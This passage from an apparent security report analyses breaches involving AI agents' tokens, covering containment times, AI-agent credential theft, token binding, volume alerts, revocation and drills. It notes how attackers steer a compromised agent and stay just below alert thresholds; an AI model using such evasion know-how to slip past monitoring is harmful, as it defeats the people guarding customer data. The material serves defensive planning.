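The time to containment was five days, but all the bulk copying happened on the last day. An alert about the first login would have given the company days to prevent the copying, far more time than an alert once it had begun, because the agent was sending requests rapidly. A rate limit would have reduced the loss even if nobody had noticed anything. WorkOS lists the kinds of data the agent obtained but not the number of people affected, so the amplification factor is unknown.

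### How long past compromises lasted

| Case | Time to containment | What ended the access |
|---|---|---|
| 23andMe | 163 days | The company ended all logged-in sessions |
| Drift | 12 days from the first known export; 142–172 from the first GitHub access | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the app's Salesforce tokens; the email tokens lasted about a week longer |
| WorkOS | 5 days | The company took the tool off the public internet |
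| Composio | About 8 hours for GitHub tokens; almost 3 days until the company began deleting all old API keys | The company revoked tokens and deleted keys |
| Google Docs worm | About an hour | Google stopped the app, whose tokens it had issued itself |

The Composio figures are the least certain. Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity from 1:05 to 9:15 a.m. on 21 May, but it didn't say when the attacker first entered its internal tool.

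The time to contain a compromise is the time to notice it plus the time to respond. At 23andMe, 155 of the 163 days passed before an employee saw the data for sale. At Composio, responding seems to have taken longer than noticing, because the company had to cancel tokens at many other services.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time, the time from intrusion to detection, was 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. With the sales agent's cap, 14 days would expose up to 7,000 customer records. In espionage cases the median was 122 days, long enough to copy the whole database despite the cap. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases, so a company also needs a process for investigating warnings from outsiders, such as the one 23andMe dismissed as a hoax.

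### How quickly attackers now move

Reports from 2026 suggest that AI is shortening the time defenders have to respond. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of a group it calls Storm-0940. The group used ARTEX AI agents to break into organisations' cloud systems, and in several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. It also attacked customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company, using stolen credentials for a backup service that the customers had connected to their Microsoft 365 systems.

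The ConnectWise attack involved up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, however, and nearly 98% of the sign-in activity ended in a lockout, which is a kind of rate limit. Microsoft counted more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October. At the peak rate, that many attempts would take about 38 minutes, so the attackers can't have kept up that rate all day.

In another case, criminals broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built AI agents there that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents fixed their own technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. The credentials belonged to third parties, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026),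 so the attack was not only fast but also extended the harm beyond the first organisation.

People still seem to direct many of these attacks. In September Google said it had not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous groups of agents. But Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found that the company's data on the ConnectWise attack was consistent with a person steering scripted tools.

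Attacks have also become faster for reasons other than AI. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then hand the access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant did not consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI.

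These reports come from companies that sell security, and they concentrate on striking cases, so three hours is probably not typical. It is still a sensible figure to plan for. If an alert arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the attacker has 64 hours. The cap limits the loss over that time to 1,500 customer records, whereas without it the attacker could take the whole database by Friday evening.

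### Making a stolen token less useful

A thief can't always use a token that is still valid. Okta, which sells login software, was a Drift customer, and the attackers tried to use its stolen tokens to get into its customer database. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* says the company's own controls blocked the attempts.

Several controls can make a copied token useless, but most of them don't affect an attacker who is steering the agent:

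| Control | Thief using a copied token elsewhere | Attacker steering the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived access token | Loses access when it expires, unless the thief can also get new ones | Keeps access, because the agent gets new tokens |
| Token bound to one client | Can't use it without the client's private key | Keeps access |
| Address restriction | Can't use it from an address that isn't on the list | Keeps access |
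| Cap enforced by the database | Gets records only at the permitted rate | Gets records only at the permitted rate |
| Revocation | Loses access | Loses access to that service |

**Short-lived tokens** limit the time in the formula. If the sales agent's database token expires after an hour, a thief who has only that token can use it for at most an hour. But the thief could still take the full daily allowance of 500 records in that time. A cap of 50 records an hour would reduce the loss to 50. Neither limit helps much if the thief also has a working refresh token.

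Expiry is more useful against forgotten credentials. A rule that cancels any credential unused for 90 days would probably have removed Klue's abandoned one long before the attack.

**Client-bound tokens** work only for the app that received them. In DPoP, the IETF's 2023 standard for such tokens, the app creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and uses it to sign a short proof for each request. The service checks the signature against the key recorded for the token. Someone who copies only the token can't produce the signature.

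A thief who takes over a vendor's server may find the private key stored beside the tokens. The vendor can prevent this by keeping the key in hardware that signs requests but never reveals the key. The thief could then use the tokens only while inside the vendor's systems, so removing the thief would end their access to every customer. Both the app and the service have to support tokens that require these signatures, so a company can't adopt them alone.

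With **address restrictions**, a service accepts a token only from listed internet addresses. They are simple, but they fail if the attacker can send requests from a listed address. In the six-hour attack, according to SiliconANGLE, the traffic came from the victim's own addresses and so looked legitimate. Address restrictions can also block real customers. Composio restricted existing API keys to the addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the incident. Customers whose address had changed, or who were using a VPN, then got errors with valid keys. Those without a fixed address had to create a new, unrestricted key and lost the protection.

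### Alerts on unusual volume

Kutscher recommends looking for unusual bulk requests and suspicious use of connection tokens, because attackers change their addresses and software too quickly for lists of known ones to be enough. The sales agent normally reads about 100 customer records a day, so the company might set an alert at 200 and keep the cap at 500. The database should count the records read, for the same reason it has to enforce the cap.

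A careful attacker can stay below the alert. If the agent normally reads 100 records a day, the attacker can read almost 100 more without triggering it. That is only about 500 records over five days, but the attack may last much longer because nobody is alerted. If it lasted 163 days, as the 23andMe attack did, the attacker could take about 16,300 records, far more than the 2,500 from a fast attack stopped after five days. A second alert on the monthly total would help, since the agent would have read about 6,000 records instead of the usual 3,000.

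The company must also keep its logs long enough to find out when an intruder's access began. Some intruders in Mandiant's investigations stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep logs for only 90 days.

### Why a deleted connection may still work

When a user deletes a connection on an agent's settings page, the connector might delete only its own copy of the token. The service that issued the token will keep accepting any other copy until the token expires or someone asks the service to revoke it.

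The IETF published a standard in 2013 for how an app asks a service to cancel a token it issued. The app sends the token to a special address at the service, which then cancels it. Composio has a separate revoke function that makes this request where it can, and advises customers to use it instead of just deleting the connection.

The service can refuse to revoke a token, as Google does for some apps that an administrator approved. Google also refuses if someone has disabled or deleted the app's registration, even though the token may still work. A vendor that shuts down its compromised app first could therefore make the tokens harder to revoke. It is safer to revoke the tokens, check that they no longer work, and then remove the app.

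API keys are often harder to cancel than OAuth tokens. A user typically creates a key in her own service account and pastes it into the agent's settings. The agent's company can then use the key, but many services let only the account's owner cancel it. Composio lists seven connectors for which it could revoke keys itself. For most others, it had to ask its customers to ask their users to replace the keys. It also contacted more than 50 other providers so they could cancel exposed credentials, including those whose owners Composio had no direct contact with.

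Services can shorten this chain by warning one another automatically. The OpenID Foundation, an industry group that writes login standards, has published the Shared Signals Framework for this. A service can use it to tell others that it has ended a user's session or that someone may have taken over her account, and each recipient decides whether to log her out. This resembles the "single sign-off" that Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed in 2018. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) called the Drift theft a wake-up call for adopting IPSIE, a related effort to make companies' login and security systems work together.

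Such signals can speed up the response to an attack, but they don't help anyone notice it. They reach only services that have agreed to exchange them, which are unlikely to include every small vendor that holds a key. A mistaken signal from the first service can also log the user out of every service that receives it.

### A revocation drill

A company can find most of these problems before an attack by practising. For the sales agent, the drill could go like this:

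1. Without warning, a manager announces that someone has taken over the agent, and starts a clock.
2. Staff list every token the agent holds and every credential it could ever read. This includes the 40 in the files, because an attacker may have copied them before the company moved them.
3. They revoke test copies of the tokens and credentials, then try to use each one. A token counts as revoked only when the service rejects it.
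4. They record which ones they couldn't revoke and who can.
5. They reconnect the agent and record how long it was out of use.

Suppose the first drill gives these results. The suggested targets keep the total time for listing and revoking below the three hours in Microsoft's fastest cases.

| Measure | Target | First drill |
|---|---|---|
| Time to list all tokens and credentials | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
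| Further time to revoke those the company can revoke | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Share the company can't revoke itself | Under 5%, with a named contact for each | 5 of 43 (12%) |
| Time until the agent works again | Half a day | 1 day |

The company would learn most from the five credentials it couldn't revoke. If they belong to suppliers, it can ask each supplier for an emergency contact, or replace the keys with tokens it can cancel. An up-to-date inventory should save most of the four hours spent on listing.

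The drill doesn't measure how long it takes to notice an attack, which was most of the delay at 23andMe and WorkOS. A tester can measure this by using the agent's token to read invented records at an unusual rate, without telling the staff who watch the alerts. At least one test should be at a weekend. A drill with test tokens also doesn't show what breaks when the real ones stop working, so the company should occasionally revoke a real token at a quiet time.

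### False alarms and mass revocation

Suppose the alert on the sales agent gives a false alarm once every 100 days. At the attack rates assumed earlier, a real takeover happens about once in ten years, so there would be about 37 false alarms for each real one. If each takes half an hour to check, that is less than 20 hours of work in ten years. If each alarm instead automatically revoked the agent's tokens and stopped its work for half a day, the agent would lose about 18 days of work to false alarms over the same period.

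A company with 1,000 such agents would get ten false alarms a day, and its staff might start dismissing them by reflex, as people do with approval requests. One middle option is an automatic response that is easy to undo, such as having the database stop showing the agent records until someone has checked the alert. Staff would revoke the tokens only if the activity still looked suspicious.

Revoking every customer's tokens at once is much more disruptive. Composio warned that revoking the 5,241 API keys most at risk might have caused outages for its customers. It also deleted all other old keys, which cut off service for customers who had not yet created new ones. Cancelling every connection would have made more than 300 users reconnect for each connection that had leaked. At a minute each, reconnecting all 1.7 million would take about 28,000 hours.

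Composio didn't know at first which tokens the attacker had, so waiting for certainty would have been risky too. It immediately revoked the credentials it had confirmed were leaked. Less than two hours after first warning about API keys in its bulletin, Composio announced there that it was revoking the keys most likely to have leaked. The other customers had about 18 hours to replace their keys.

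Such notice prevents outages but gives a thief more time. The sales company would face the same choice if it had to replace the agent's database token. With the cap, a thief could take at most 500 more customer records during a day's notice, which might be acceptable if revoking the token immediately would leave hundreds of customers without a reply. If there were no cap, the company would have to revoke the token at once.
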